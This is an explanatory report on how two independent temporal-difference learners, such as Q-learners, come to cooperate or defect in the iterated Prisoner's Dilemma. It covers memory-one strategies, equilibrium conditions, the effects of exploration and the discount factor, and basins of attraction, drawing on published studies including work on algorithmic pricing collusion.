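# How two independent temporal-difference learners come to cooperate in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

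## The game, the learners and the question

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and it has become the standard simple model of situations in which individual incentives work against a common interest. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

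Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. A temporal-difference learner, a common kind of reinforcement learner, estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus its estimate of the reward still to come. This report is about what happens when two such learners play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Neither is told to cooperate or can see the other's estimates. They come to cooperate in most rounds under some conditions and always defect under others.

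Much of the recent work comes from economists who study pricing software. Two sellers in one market face something close to this game. Holding a high price resembles cooperation, undercutting resembles defection, and cooperation between the sellers is collusion from the customer's point of view. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, describe the Prisoner's Dilemma as a pricing game with only two actions, which they chose because strategies in larger pricing games are hard to describe. Other researchers want learners to cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, hope to guide the design of learning algorithms meant to cooperate, and to explain cooperation among people and animals where an evolutionary account is unlikely.

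### One round and endless rounds

Four payoffs define the game. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects on a cooperator; R, the reward, to each of two cooperators; P, the punishment, to each of two defectors; and S, the "sucker's payoff", to a player who cooperates with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The worked numbers below use one set of payoffs that Barfuss and Meylahn study:

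| Payoff to the first player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | R = 1 | S = −0.2 |
| First player defects | T = 1.5 | P = 0 |

The iterated game usually has a second condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, steady cooperation earns each player 1 per round, and taking turns earns 0.65.

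In a single round, defecting earns a player 0.5 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 0.2 more if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and get 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The players also defect in every round if the number of rounds is fixed and known. They defect in the last round because it is the same as a single round. Their choices in the round before it can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round.

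If the game repeats for ever, there is no last round for that reasoning to start from, and a player who defects in one round may lose something in later ones. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight on next round's value relative to this round's. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for ever. With δ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to each player. Defecting brings 1.5 immediately and nothing afterwards, so neither player gains by it and the two strategies form an equilibrium. With δ = 0.2, continued cooperation is worth only 1.25, which is less than 1.5, so the threat no longer deters defection.

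Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the endless game. Against a player who always defects, each act of cooperation reduces the cooperator's payoff by 0.2 and brings no later gain. Repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing this one, so the outcome depends on how the players reach an equilibrium as well as on which equilibria exist.

Studies use different payoff numbers, but adding a constant to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change any player's preferences. Any version can therefore be rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0. Kasberger and colleagues fix T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 and set R at 32, 40 or 48. After rescaling, their game with R = 32 has T ≈ 3.57 and S ≈ −1.86, and the one with R = 40 has T ≈ 1.67 and S ≈ −0.87. The game with R = 48 has T ≈ 1.09 and S ≈ −0.57, a much weaker temptation than in the running example. The simulations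 in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) fix T = 1 and S = 0 and vary R and P. On that scale, the running example has R ≈ 0.71 and P ≈ 0.12.

### The memory-one state

The threat that sustains cooperation in the endless game requires a player to act differently after a defection than after cooperation. A learner without memory cannot do this because its table contains only two numbers, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and it uses the same two whatever the other player has just done.

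The usual remedy is to give the learner a state, a description of the current situation that selects which row of the table to use. The memory-one state is the pair of actions from the previous round, with the learner's own action first, so the four possible states are CC, CD, DC and DD. If the first learner cooperated and the second defected, the first is now in state CD and the second is in DC.

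Four states and two actions give a table of eight entries. Each entry is a Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the learner's current estimate of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s. (S without a subscript or brackets always means the payoff; lower-case s means the state.) The action with the higher Q-value in each state is the greedy action for that state. A strategy is a list of four greedy actions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and two learners with separate tables can form 16 × 16 = 256 strategy pairs.

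Those numbers grow quickly with memory. A learner that remembers two rounds has 16 states and 65,536 possible strategies. Kasberger and colleagues run learners with up to three rounds of memory, but most studies use one round, which leaves few enough strategies to list them all.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the problem further by having both players act from one shared table. This self-play leaves only the 16 pairs in which both players follow the same strategy, which makes proofs easier. But it is a strong assumption, because independent learners have separate tables, which can come to hold different values.

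Six of the 16 strategies come up often enough to need names.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | AllD, AD |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | AllC, AC |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | TFT |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | GT |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | Pavlov, WSLS, "perfect tit-for-tat" |
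| Win-shift, lose-shift | D | D | D | C | Lose-shift in Bertrand and colleagues; anti-grim-trigger in Meylahn and Schäfer |

Grim trigger here means the memory-one form, which looks back only one round. A textbook grim-trigger player remembers a defection for ever, but this version resumes cooperation if both players happen to cooperate.

Several of these rows differ by a single letter, but pairs of players who follow them behave quite differently after a mistake. If two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and one defects by accident, that player is then in DC and the other in CD. With two tit-for-tat players, the victim defects while the offender cooperates, and they swap moves every round until another accident. Two grim-trigger players both defect, and go on defecting until both cooperate by accident in the same round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also both defect,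 but only once, because that round puts them in DD, where their strategy is to cooperate. Two always-cooperate players keep cooperating.

Two players who follow win-shift, lose-shift never settle into cooperation, even without accidents. They cooperate after mutual defection and defect after mutual cooperation, so they cooperate in exactly half of all rounds.

### The update and the choice

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the most common temporal-difference rule in this literature. In each round both learners look up their current state and choose an action. Each receives its payoff, r. The two actions just played form the new state, s′, and each learner then updates the one entry it has just used:

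Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is r + δ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the two actions a′ available in the new state. Each update moves the old estimate toward the target by a fraction α of the gap between them. This fraction, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. The other seven entries stay the same.

Suppose a learner is in state DD with α = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and Q(DD, D) = 2, and defection is its greedy action there. Both players defect, so the reward is 0 and the new state is DD again, where the highest Q-value is still 2. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is 0.2 below the old estimate. The update closes a tenth of that gap, so the new estimate is 1.98.

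A small change of this kind can alter behaviour. If Q(DD, C) were 1.99, the learner would begin the round preferring to defect after mutual defection and end it preferring to cooperate. The difference between the two entries in the same row is the value gap, and the learner's greedy action flips whenever the gap changes sign. The learner can therefore switch to cooperation because its estimated value of defection has fallen, even if its estimated value of cooperation has not risen.

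If the other player instead cooperates by chance in the same situation, the learner earns 1.5 and moves to state DC. If the best entry in that row is also 2, the target is 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3 and the estimate rises from 2 to 2.13. This one increase more than offsets the decreases from six rounds of mutual defection. The estimated value of defection therefore depends heavily on how often the other player cooperates, and that frequency changes as the other player learns.

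SARSA and expected SARSA differ from Q-learning only in the target. Instead of the maximum, SARSA uses the Q-value of the action that the learner actually takes next, even if that action is an experiment. Expected SARSA, the rule that Barfuss and Meylahn use, takes the average of the two Q-values in the new state, weighted by the learner's probability of choosing each action.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes on-policy methods, which evaluate the same rule of behaviour that generates the data, from off-policy methods, which learn about one rule from data that another generates. Q-learning is off-policy because it values the future as though the learner were about to stop experimenting. SARSA and Expected SARSA are on-policy and account for the reward the learner will lose by continuing to experiment. The three methods' update targets become more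 similar as the learner experiments less.

A learner needs to experiment because, if it always took its greedy action, it might never discover that the other action had become better. Under the ε-greedy rule, the learner takes its greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the two actions at random with equal probability. Half of those random picks are the greedy action, so the learner takes the less valued action with probability ε/2, or one round in 20 on average when ε = 0.1. Bertrand and colleagues use ε for the probability of taking the less valued action, so their ε = 0.1 is ε = 0.2 in the notation here.

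These accidents affect some strategies more than others. With ε = 0.1, at least one of two players departs from its greedy action in nearly 10% of rounds, but both do so in only one round in 400. Two grim-trigger players who are cooperating therefore have about a 1 in 10 chance of leaving mutual cooperation each round, and after that about a 1 in 400 chance of returning to it each round.

Some studies keep the exploration rate ε constant, so the learners can still respond to change. Others reduce it over time. Kasberger and colleagues let it decline exponentially, so that the two learners eventually follow fixed strategies, which the researchers can read off the learners' tables.

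### What the discount factor means for a learner

In the theory of repeated games, δ describes either how much the players care about the future or how likely they are to meet again. Laboratory experiments use the second meaning. After each round the game ends with probability 1 − δ, so δ = 0.9 gives a game of ten rounds on average.

In a learner's update, δ multiplies the value of the next state. When δ is 0, the target is the immediate reward alone, so each entry settles near the average one-round payoff of its action. In the running example, that payoff is between 0.2 and 0.5 higher for defection than for cooperation in every state, whatever fixed strategy the other player follows. Cooperation can have the higher entry only if δ is above 0 and cooperating leads to a state with a higher value than defecting does. A larger δ gives that difference more weight.

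A higher discount factor δ also makes the Q-values larger. Permanent mutual cooperation is worth 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply every reward by 1 − δ to keep their Q-values between S and T. Dividing their Q-values by 1 − δ puts them on the scale used here.

Papers differ on whether δ belongs to the game or to the learner. Kasberger and colleagues treat it as part of the environment because they want to compare algorithms with people who face the same chance of another round. Yet their learners can train for up to a billion rounds with no random ending, and δ appears only in their update rule. Meylahn and Schäfer list δ with α and ε among the algorithm's settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) takes this view furthest by modeling a contest in which two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor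 before their Q-learners compete on price.

The choice affects what a result such as "cooperation requires a high discount factor" means. In a simulation, it is always a statement about how somebody configured the software, and it may also be a statement about encounters that are likely to continue.

### Why the single-learner guarantees fail

In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that a lone Q-learner finds an optimal strategy in any finite Markov decision process, provided it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, and those probabilities do not change over time.

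A player with a fixed memory-one strategy is such an environment. Its reaction depends only on which of the four states the game is in, so a Q-learner that satisfies the conditions will find the best response to it. A second learner breaks the condition, because its reaction to a given state changes as it updates its own table.

The running example, with δ = 0.9 and no exploration, shows the size of the effect. If the other player always defects, the correct values in state DD are 0 for defecting and −0.2 for cooperating, so the learner should defect. If the other player switches to win-stay, lose-shift, it will cooperate after DD and keep cooperating as long as the learner does. The correct values become 9.6 for defecting and 10 for cooperating. Both values have risen by about 10, and cooperating is now the better action. The learner's estimates still fit the other player's old strategy.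 It corrects them by a fraction α at a time, and each action it takes in the meantime affects the other player's table.

This problem is generally called non-stationarity. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) defines independent learners as agents that treat every other agent as part of the environment. The environment then appears to change for reasons they cannot observe. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that a learner's expected return can change even while its own behaviour stays the same. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that independent learners may fail to converge except in a few special settings, but notes that they often perform acceptably in practice.

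Without the guarantee, two learners could still settle down, and they could still cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that the current state and both learners' Q-values together determine, by a fixed rule, the probabilities of everything that comes next. But using that rule means following 16 continuously varying Q-values at once, which they consider intractable. Knowing only which of the 256 strategy pairs the learners are playing is not enough to predict what comes next, because the same pair lasts longer when the gaps between Q-values are wide. Researchers have therefore approached the problem piecemeal, by calculating equilibria, averaging out the randomness, proving results for simplified learners, and running simulations.

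### When is it cooperation, and what sustains it?

These approaches measure cooperation in several ways. Barfuss and Meylahn mostly report the share of simulated runs that are in the win-stay, lose-shift pair at a given time. Meylahn and Schäfer report occupation time, the share of all rounds that the learners spend in a given strategy pair or state. Kasberger and colleagues count cooperative actions over 1,000 rounds after learning has stopped. Bertrand and colleagues call any strategy other than always-defect "collusive", and in their main theorem with exploration they count win-shift, lose-shift as cooperative, although a pair that follows it cooperates in half of its actions. A report that learners "cooperate 80% of the time" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers.

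A high rate of cooperation also doesn't show what would happen if one player defected. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player who defects on a cooperator earns 1.5, then 0 in a round of mutual defection, after which cooperation resumes. Two rounds of cooperation would have been worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 at δ = 0.9. The player loses more from the retaliation than they gain by defecting, so the threat of retaliation deters defection. Bertrand and colleagues regard cooperation as stronger and more strategic when the response to a defection is itself part of an equilibrium than when there is no credible deterrence. Learners without memory sometimes cooperate too, but threats can't explain this because these learners have no way to make them.

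The difference matters a great deal for antitrust, because economists commonly reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. It also affects how robust the cooperation is, since any player that discovers its partner never retaliates can exploit it. Early simulations in the 1990s found little cooperation between two Q-learners, but later work has found a good deal under particular payoffs and settings. When and why do two such learners come to cooperate, and does the prospect of retaliation sustain their cooperation?

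## Equilibrium calculations: which strategies two learners can settle on

Given enough time, a learner facing a fixed memory-one strategy will find the best reply to it. Two learners can therefore settle permanently only on a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Otherwise, at least one learner would eventually learn that another strategy is better and switch to it. There are only 256 possible pairs, so researchers can find the ones that meet this condition by algebra, without simulating any learning.

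*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) examines the 16 pairs in which both players use the same strategy. In its idealised learning process, the players take turns. One holds its strategy fixed while the other learns until its Q-values are exactly right, then they swap. The pair is in equilibrium when each player's strategy is already its best reply to the other's. Apart from exact ties, only three strategies can form such an equilibrium: always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Always-defect does so under any payoffs and any discount factor, while the other two need a discount factor above a threshold.

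That left open whether two players with different strategies could also be in equilibrium. In *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One in Symmetric Two-Player, Two-Action Games*, Meylahn and Janssen (2022) used computer algebra to find every pair of strategies that can be an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only ones are the three that Usui and Ueda had found. Meylahn and Janssen also studied the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and the hawk-dove game, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The only pair that can be an equilibrium in all three games is the one in which both players use win-stay, lose-shift.

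### Testing a strategy against itself

A Q-value is exactly right when further updates no longer move it on average. That happens when each entry equals its own average target:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) ]

These are the Bellman equations, and the average is over what the other player might do in state s. If the other player follows a fixed strategy and never explores, its action in each state is certain, so no average is needed. The table has eight entries, so there are eight equations. To test a strategy, Usui and Ueda assume that both players follow it, solve for the eight values and compare the two values in each row. The strategy passes if the action it prescribes has the higher value in all four rows.

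Always-cooperate played against itself is not an equilibrium. In the running example with δ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 10. Defecting once and then cooperating is worth 1.5 + 9 = 10.5, because the other player keeps cooperating regardless. Defection therefore has the higher value in every row.

The strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection, which Meylahn and Schäfer call anti-grim-trigger, fails in a less obvious way. A player who defects when it prescribes cooperation earns 1.5 instead of 1, and the next state is DC instead of CC. But the strategy prescribes mutual defection after either state, so the future is the same and the extra 0.5 is pure gain. No discount factor can repair this. (Usui and Ueda use the name "anti-Grim" for another strategy, which defects only after mutual cooperation. It fails too.)

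The test covers all four states, even though two players who follow a strategy without error may never visit some of them. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies remain best replies after every history of play. Against a memory-one opponent, only the last round of a history affects what follows, so a strategy that is the best reply in all four states is the best reply after every history. Passing the test is therefore enough for subgame perfection, although Usui and Ueda expected their test to be weaker because a history can be arbitrarily long. Bertrand and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to prove that always-defect and win-stay, lose-shift are subgame perfect, checking in each state that a single deviation doesn't benefit the player.

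### Why tit-for-tat fails

Tit-for-tat, probably the most famous strategy for the iterated game, is surprisingly absent from the list. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating will cooperate forever, and at δ = 0.9 neither can gain by doing anything else. The strategy is left off because of how it plays in states that the players would reach only after a mistake.

If a learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, the opponent will cooperate next in both CC and CD, because the learner has just cooperated. The two states differ only in the opponent's last move, which does not affect its later moves. Each action must therefore have the same value after CD as after CC. But for the learner to play tit-for-tat too, cooperation would need the higher value after CC and defection the higher value after CD, which is impossible if the values are the same in both states. The same conflict arises in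 states DC and DD.

The actual values in the running example at δ = 0.9 show what the learner should do instead:

| State | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| CC or CD | 10 | 9.42 |
| DC or DD | 8.8 | 7.92 |

Cooperation is better in every row, so the best reply to tit-for-tat is always-cooperate. Usui and Ueda explain the result by following play from state DC. If the learner also plays tit-for-tat, the two players take turns exploiting each other forever, which is worth 6.05 to the learner. If it cooperates twice in a row, it gets a payoff of −0.2 once and then returns to mutual cooperation, which is worth 8.8.

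For less patient learners, with δ between about 0.13 and 0.42, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. Below 0.13, the best reply is to always defect. Tit-for-tat is never the unique best reply to itself. It is one of several best replies only if T + S equals R + P and δ equals (T − R)/(R − S), in which case the learner is indifferent between its two actions in every state.

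### Value gaps and the patience each strategy needs

The same equations give the value gap in each state, which is the value of the prescribed action minus the value of the alternative.

When both players' strategy is to always defect, a learner that defects earns P now and one that cooperates earns S, and mutual defection follows either way. Defecting is therefore worth P − S more than cooperating in every state. This difference doesn't depend on the discount factor, so always-defect is an equilibrium however patient the learners are.

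With two win-stay, lose-shift players in state CC, cooperating yields R in this round and R in every later round. Defecting yields T now, P in the next round while both players defect, and R from then on. The two streams of payoffs differ only in the first two rounds. Cooperation loses T − R in the current round and gains R − P in the next one, so its lead is

R − T + δ(R − P).

The gap after DD is the same, because the other player cooperates there as well. After CD or DC the other player defects. If the learner also defects, it earns P and both players cooperate from the next round on. If it cooperates, it earns S, and a round of mutual defection follows before cooperation resumes. Defection is therefore better by P − S + δ(R − P). Meylahn and Schäfer point out that this gap is always larger than the one after CC or DD, by T − R + P − S, so if win-stay, lose-shift fails, it fails first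 after CC or DD.

Under grim trigger, a player who defects after CC permanently ends mutual cooperation, so cooperating in that state is worth R − T + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) more than defecting. In the other three states the opponent will always defect, so defecting is worth P − S more than cooperating, as it is against always-defect.

| Strategy of both players | State | Value gap | Running example, δ = 0.9 |
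|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Any | P − S | 0.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC or DD | R − T + δ(R − P) | 0.4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CD or DC | P − S + δ(R − P) | 1.1 |
| Grim trigger | CC | R − T + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) | 8.5 |
| Grim trigger | CD, DC or DD | P − S | 0.2 |

A strategy is an equilibrium as long as all its gaps are positive. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore requires δ > (T − R)/(R − P), which is 0.5 in the running example. Grim trigger requires δ > (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/3. Grim trigger's threshold is lower because its punishment lasts indefinitely, while win-stay, lose-shift punishes for only one round. Always-defect is therefore the only equilibrium of the three when δ is below 1/3 in this example. Always-defect and grim trigger are both equilibria between 1/3 and 0.5, and all three strategies are equilibria above 0.5.

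The discount factor δ is always below 1, so the condition for win-stay, lose-shift can only hold if T − R is smaller than R − P. Otherwise, the offender gains more by defecting than it loses in a single round of punishment, and the threat won't deter it however patient it is. In the three games of Kasberger and colleagues, win-stay, lose-shift needs δ above only 0.09 when R = 48, and above 0.67 when R = 40. When R = 32, defecting gains 18 points and a round of punishment takes away 7, so the strategy cannot be an equilibrium. Even two rounds of punishment would take away at most 14. Grim trigger can still be an equilibrium in that game when δ exceeds 0.72.

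These gaps can be small compared with the values. At δ = 0.9 in the running example, a learner facing win-stay, lose-shift has to distinguish a value of 10 from one of 9.6 to cooperate after mutual cooperation, so a 4% error in one entry is enough to make it defect.

### A simulated check, and an instructive failure

Usui and Ueda tested their thresholds in 2021 by running a Q-learner against a fixed opponent. They used T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, a learning rate of 0.2 and an exploration rate of 0.01, and averaged over 1,000 runs. With these payoffs the threshold is 2/3 for win-stay, lose-shift and 2/5 for grim trigger.

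Against win-stay, lose-shift, the learner behaved as the algebra implies, learning win-stay, lose-shift at δ = 0.9 and always-defect at δ = 0.2. Against grim trigger, it learned grim trigger at δ = 0.9, as expected, but also at δ = 0.2, where the best reply is always-defect.

This happened because the learner could try defecting on a cooperator only once per run. Its grim-trigger opponent never made mistakes, so it never cooperated again after the learner's first defection. All the learner's Q-values started at zero, and at a learning rate of 0.2 a single payoff of 6 raises the Q-value for that defection only to about 1.2, far below its correct value of 6.25. The Q-value for cooperating received many more updates and stayed higher. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent take the wrong action in 1% of rounds, mutual cooperation became possible again after a defection. The learner could then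 defect on a cooperator repeatedly, and it learned always-defect.

The algebra treats every Q-value as exact. The accuracy of a real learner's estimates depends on its experience, and the strategies determine which states it visits. The test was also easier than learning against another learner, because the opponent's strategy never changed.

### How exploration changes the conditions

Two learners that both explore never face a perfectly reliable opponent. Barfuss and Meylahn accordingly repeated the equilibrium calculation for players who follow a strategy but explore at a constant rate ε. They fix R = 1 and P = 0, as in the running example, and find that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when

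δ > [ 2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T) ] / [ 2(1 − ε)² ].

At ε = 0 the threshold reduces to T − 1, which is 0.5 in the running example. At ε = 0.1 the numerator is 0.97 and the denominator is 1.62, so the threshold rises to 0.60.

The rise comes mainly from a smaller future benefit of cooperating. After CC, at ε = 0.1, the other player cooperates with probability 0.95, so defecting gains the learner an average of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.485 in the current round, only slightly less than the 0.5 it gains without exploration. Win-stay, lose-shift players cooperate after rounds in which their actions matched, and the advantage of being in such a state falls from 1 to 0.9 because both players sometimes depart from their strategies. Cooperating produces a match with probability 0.95, and defecting produces one with probability 0.05, when the other player also defects, so cooperating raises the probability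 of a match by 0.9. The future benefit of cooperating is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times δ, and the gap is 0.81δ − 0.485.

Barfuss and Meylahn's condition applies to Expected SARSA, which, unlike Q-learning, accounts for the learner's own future exploration. Both Meylahn and Schäfer, and Bertrand and colleagues, give the exact value gaps for Q-learning. In the running example at ε = 0.1, the Q-learning gap after CC is 0.7785δ − 0.485, so the threshold is 0.62, compared with 0.60 for Expected SARSA. The thresholds differ because Expected SARSA includes the effects of accidental moves in its estimates. An accidental defection against a likely cooperator gains reward, and an accidental cooperation with a likely defector loses some, so an Expected SARSA learner values the states in which the players cooperate slightly more, relative to the others, than a Q-learner does.

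Grim trigger has a lower limit as before, but exploration also gives it an upper one:

[ 2S + ε(1 − S − T) ] / { (1 − ε)[ (2 − ε)S − εT ] } > δ > [ 2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T) ] / { (1 − ε)[ 2T − ε(S + T) ] }

The table applies Barfuss and Meylahn's conditions to the running example.

| Exploration rate ε | Win-stay, lose-shift needs δ above | Grim trigger needs δ above | Grim trigger needs δ below |
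|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

A cooperative strategy can fail because the learners are too patient. Consider a learner in state DD whose opponent plays grim trigger. The opponent will probably defect, so cooperating lowers the learner's payoff in the current round by 0.215 on average. But the opponent cooperates by accident with probability 0.05, and if the learner cooperates in the same round, the pair returns to CC and to a run of mutual cooperation. For a sufficiently patient learner, the chance of that run outweighs the immediate loss. At δ = 0.95 the chance is worth about 0.29, which is more than 0.215. The learner should then cooperate in every state, so its best reply to grim trigger is always-cooperate and the grim-trigger pair is no longer an equilibrium.

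The same calculation with Q-learning's target gives grim trigger a narrower range, from about 0.38 to 0.87. So at δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, grim trigger is barely an equilibrium for two Expected SARSA learners, but not for two Q-learners.

Too much exploration eliminates win-stay, lose-shift. In the running example, the discount-factor threshold for Expected SARSA reaches 1 when ε is about 0.33, and above that no discount factor is high enough. No amount of exploration eliminates always-defect, because defecting earns a higher reward in the current round whether or not the other player explores, and against an opponent who ignores the past, the learner's current action doesn't affect later rounds. At ε = 0.1 the gap for always-defect grows slightly, from 0.2 to 0.215, because a defector benefits when the opponent cooperates by accident.

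### How much the equilibrium pairs cooperate

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate after mutual cooperation, but accidental moves affect them very differently. The probabilities of moving between states determine the long-run share of rounds that a pair spends in each state.

At ε = 0.1, two grim-trigger players leave CC with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 per round and return to it with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. In the long run, departures must balance returns. If x is the share of rounds in CC, then

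0.0975x = 0.0025(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.025. The pair spends 2.5% of rounds in mutual cooperation.

Win-stay, lose-shift prescribes the same action to both players in every state, so their actions differ only when exactly one of them departs from the strategy, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The players therefore spend 9.5% of rounds in CD or DC and 90.5% in CC or DD. They move to CC with probability 0.95² = 0.9025 from CC or DD, and with probability 0.05² = 0.0025 from CD or DC. The share of rounds in CC is therefore 0.905 × 0.9025 + 0.095 × 0.0025, or about 82%.

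| Strategy of both players, ε = 0.1 | CC | CD or DC | DD | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 0.06 |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% | 9.5% | 88% | 0.09 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 82% | 9.5% | 9% | 0.88 |

Grim trigger ends up looking almost the same as always-defect, so Meylahn and Schäfer classify it as uncooperative, although it counts as "collusive" under Bertrand and colleagues' broader definition. Of the three strategies, only win-stay, lose-shift keeps restoring cooperation after it breaks down, which is what Barfuss and Meylahn mean by "robustly cooperative".

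Less exploration widens the difference. For a grim-trigger pair, the share of rounds in CC is exactly ε/4, so it shrinks as accidents become rarer. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.25%, compared with 98% for win-stay, lose-shift. Rarer accidents make each spell of cooperation longer, but the wait for a simultaneous accident to restart it grows much more. A grim-trigger pair can cooperate forever only if exploration stops completely while the pair is in CC.

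All these percentages assume that the players keep their strategies. But learners continue to update their tables, and even at an equilibrium, an unlucky series of rewards can change which action is greedy. Meylahn and Schäfer use the smallest value gap to compare how well different equilibria resist such changes.

### Several equilibria at once

Always-defect is an equilibrium wherever win-stay, lose-shift is. For two Q-learners in the running example with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, these are the only two equilibria. Both solve the Bellman equations exactly, even though win-stay, lose-shift earns each player 0.88 per round and always-defect earns only 0.06. A learner at either equilibrium would gain nothing by changing its greedy actions.

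Learners with longer memories have more strategies they could settle on. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) applies the turn-taking test to strategies that depend on the previous two rounds and presents three that pass. It also proves that any equilibrium of this kind remains one if both players learn with still longer memories, because a player gains nothing by remembering more than its opponent reacts to.

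Which equilibrium the players reach depends on the starting strategy, even in Usui and Ueda's orderly process. Suppose that the second player begins with win-stay, lose-shift, at δ = 0.9 and without exploration. The first player learns the same strategy, and the process stops with both cooperating. If the second player begins with tit-for-tat instead, with the same payoffs and discount factor, the first learns always-cooperate. The second player then learns to exploit this by switching to always-defect. The first player responds with always-defect, and the process stops with both defecting.

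Ordinary learners both update their tables in every round, without taking turns or waiting for their estimates to become exact, so each may switch strategy while the other is still adjusting to the previous switch. They can also spend long periods at strategy pairs that are not equilibria. In preliminary simulations, Meylahn and Schäfer often found both players following always-cooperate or both following anti-grim-trigger, and neither pair is an equilibrium. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that it matters which equilibrium the learners reach, and that this depends on the dynamics of learning. None of the thresholds includes the learning rate or the initial Q-values, although both affect each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the learners reach it.

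## Averaged dynamics and proofs: how learners move from defection to cooperation

A basin of attraction is easiest to measure when learning is deterministic, because researchers can then trace each starting point to a single outcome. The studies that do this differ mainly in how much a learner changes at each step, which strongly affects how often the learners end up cooperating.

### Jumping straight to the best reply

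The largest possible step is to switch fully to the best reply to the other player's current strategy. *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (Meylahn, 2021), an early version of Meylahn and Janssen's paper, represents this process as a network of the 256 strategy pairs. A single arrow leads from each pair to the one in which each player has adopted the best reply to the other's previous strategy. Both players switch simultaneously, so each responds to a strategy that the other is giving up. An equilibrium is a pair whose arrow leads back to itself.

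Drawing the network requires only the best reply to each of the 16 strategies. In the running example, with δ = 0.9 and no exploration, always-defect is the best reply to nine of them, including always-cooperate. Four more lead to always-defect indirectly. For example, the best reply to tit-for-tat is always-cooperate, and the best reply to always-cooperate is always-defect. Grim trigger is the best reply only to itself.

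Win-stay, lose-shift is the best reply to itself and to its mirror image, a strategy that cooperates only after rounds in which the two players' actions differed. It exploits the mirror image because, once their actions differ, the mirror-image player keeps cooperating while the win-stay, lose-shift player keeps defecting. The mirror image is not the best reply to any strategy, so players can start with it but never switch to it.

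Following the arrows from all 256 pairs gives these outcomes:

| Where the players end up | Starting pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both always-defect | 169 | 66% |
| A cycle between two pairs | 82 | 32% |
| Both win-stay, lose-shift | 4 | 1.6% |
| Both grim trigger | 1 | 0.4% |

The cycles arise because the players switch simultaneously. If one player always defects and the other plays grim trigger, each adopts the other's strategy, and they keep swapping forever. Meylahn found three such cycles with T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and δ = 0.8, one for each combination of two different equilibrium strategies. At δ = 0.2, every pair of strategies led to both players always defecting within two steps.

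Barfuss and Meylahn searched across all payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates, and found that the basin of win-stay, lose-shift never exceeds four of the 256 pairs (1.56%). The running example reaches that maximum.

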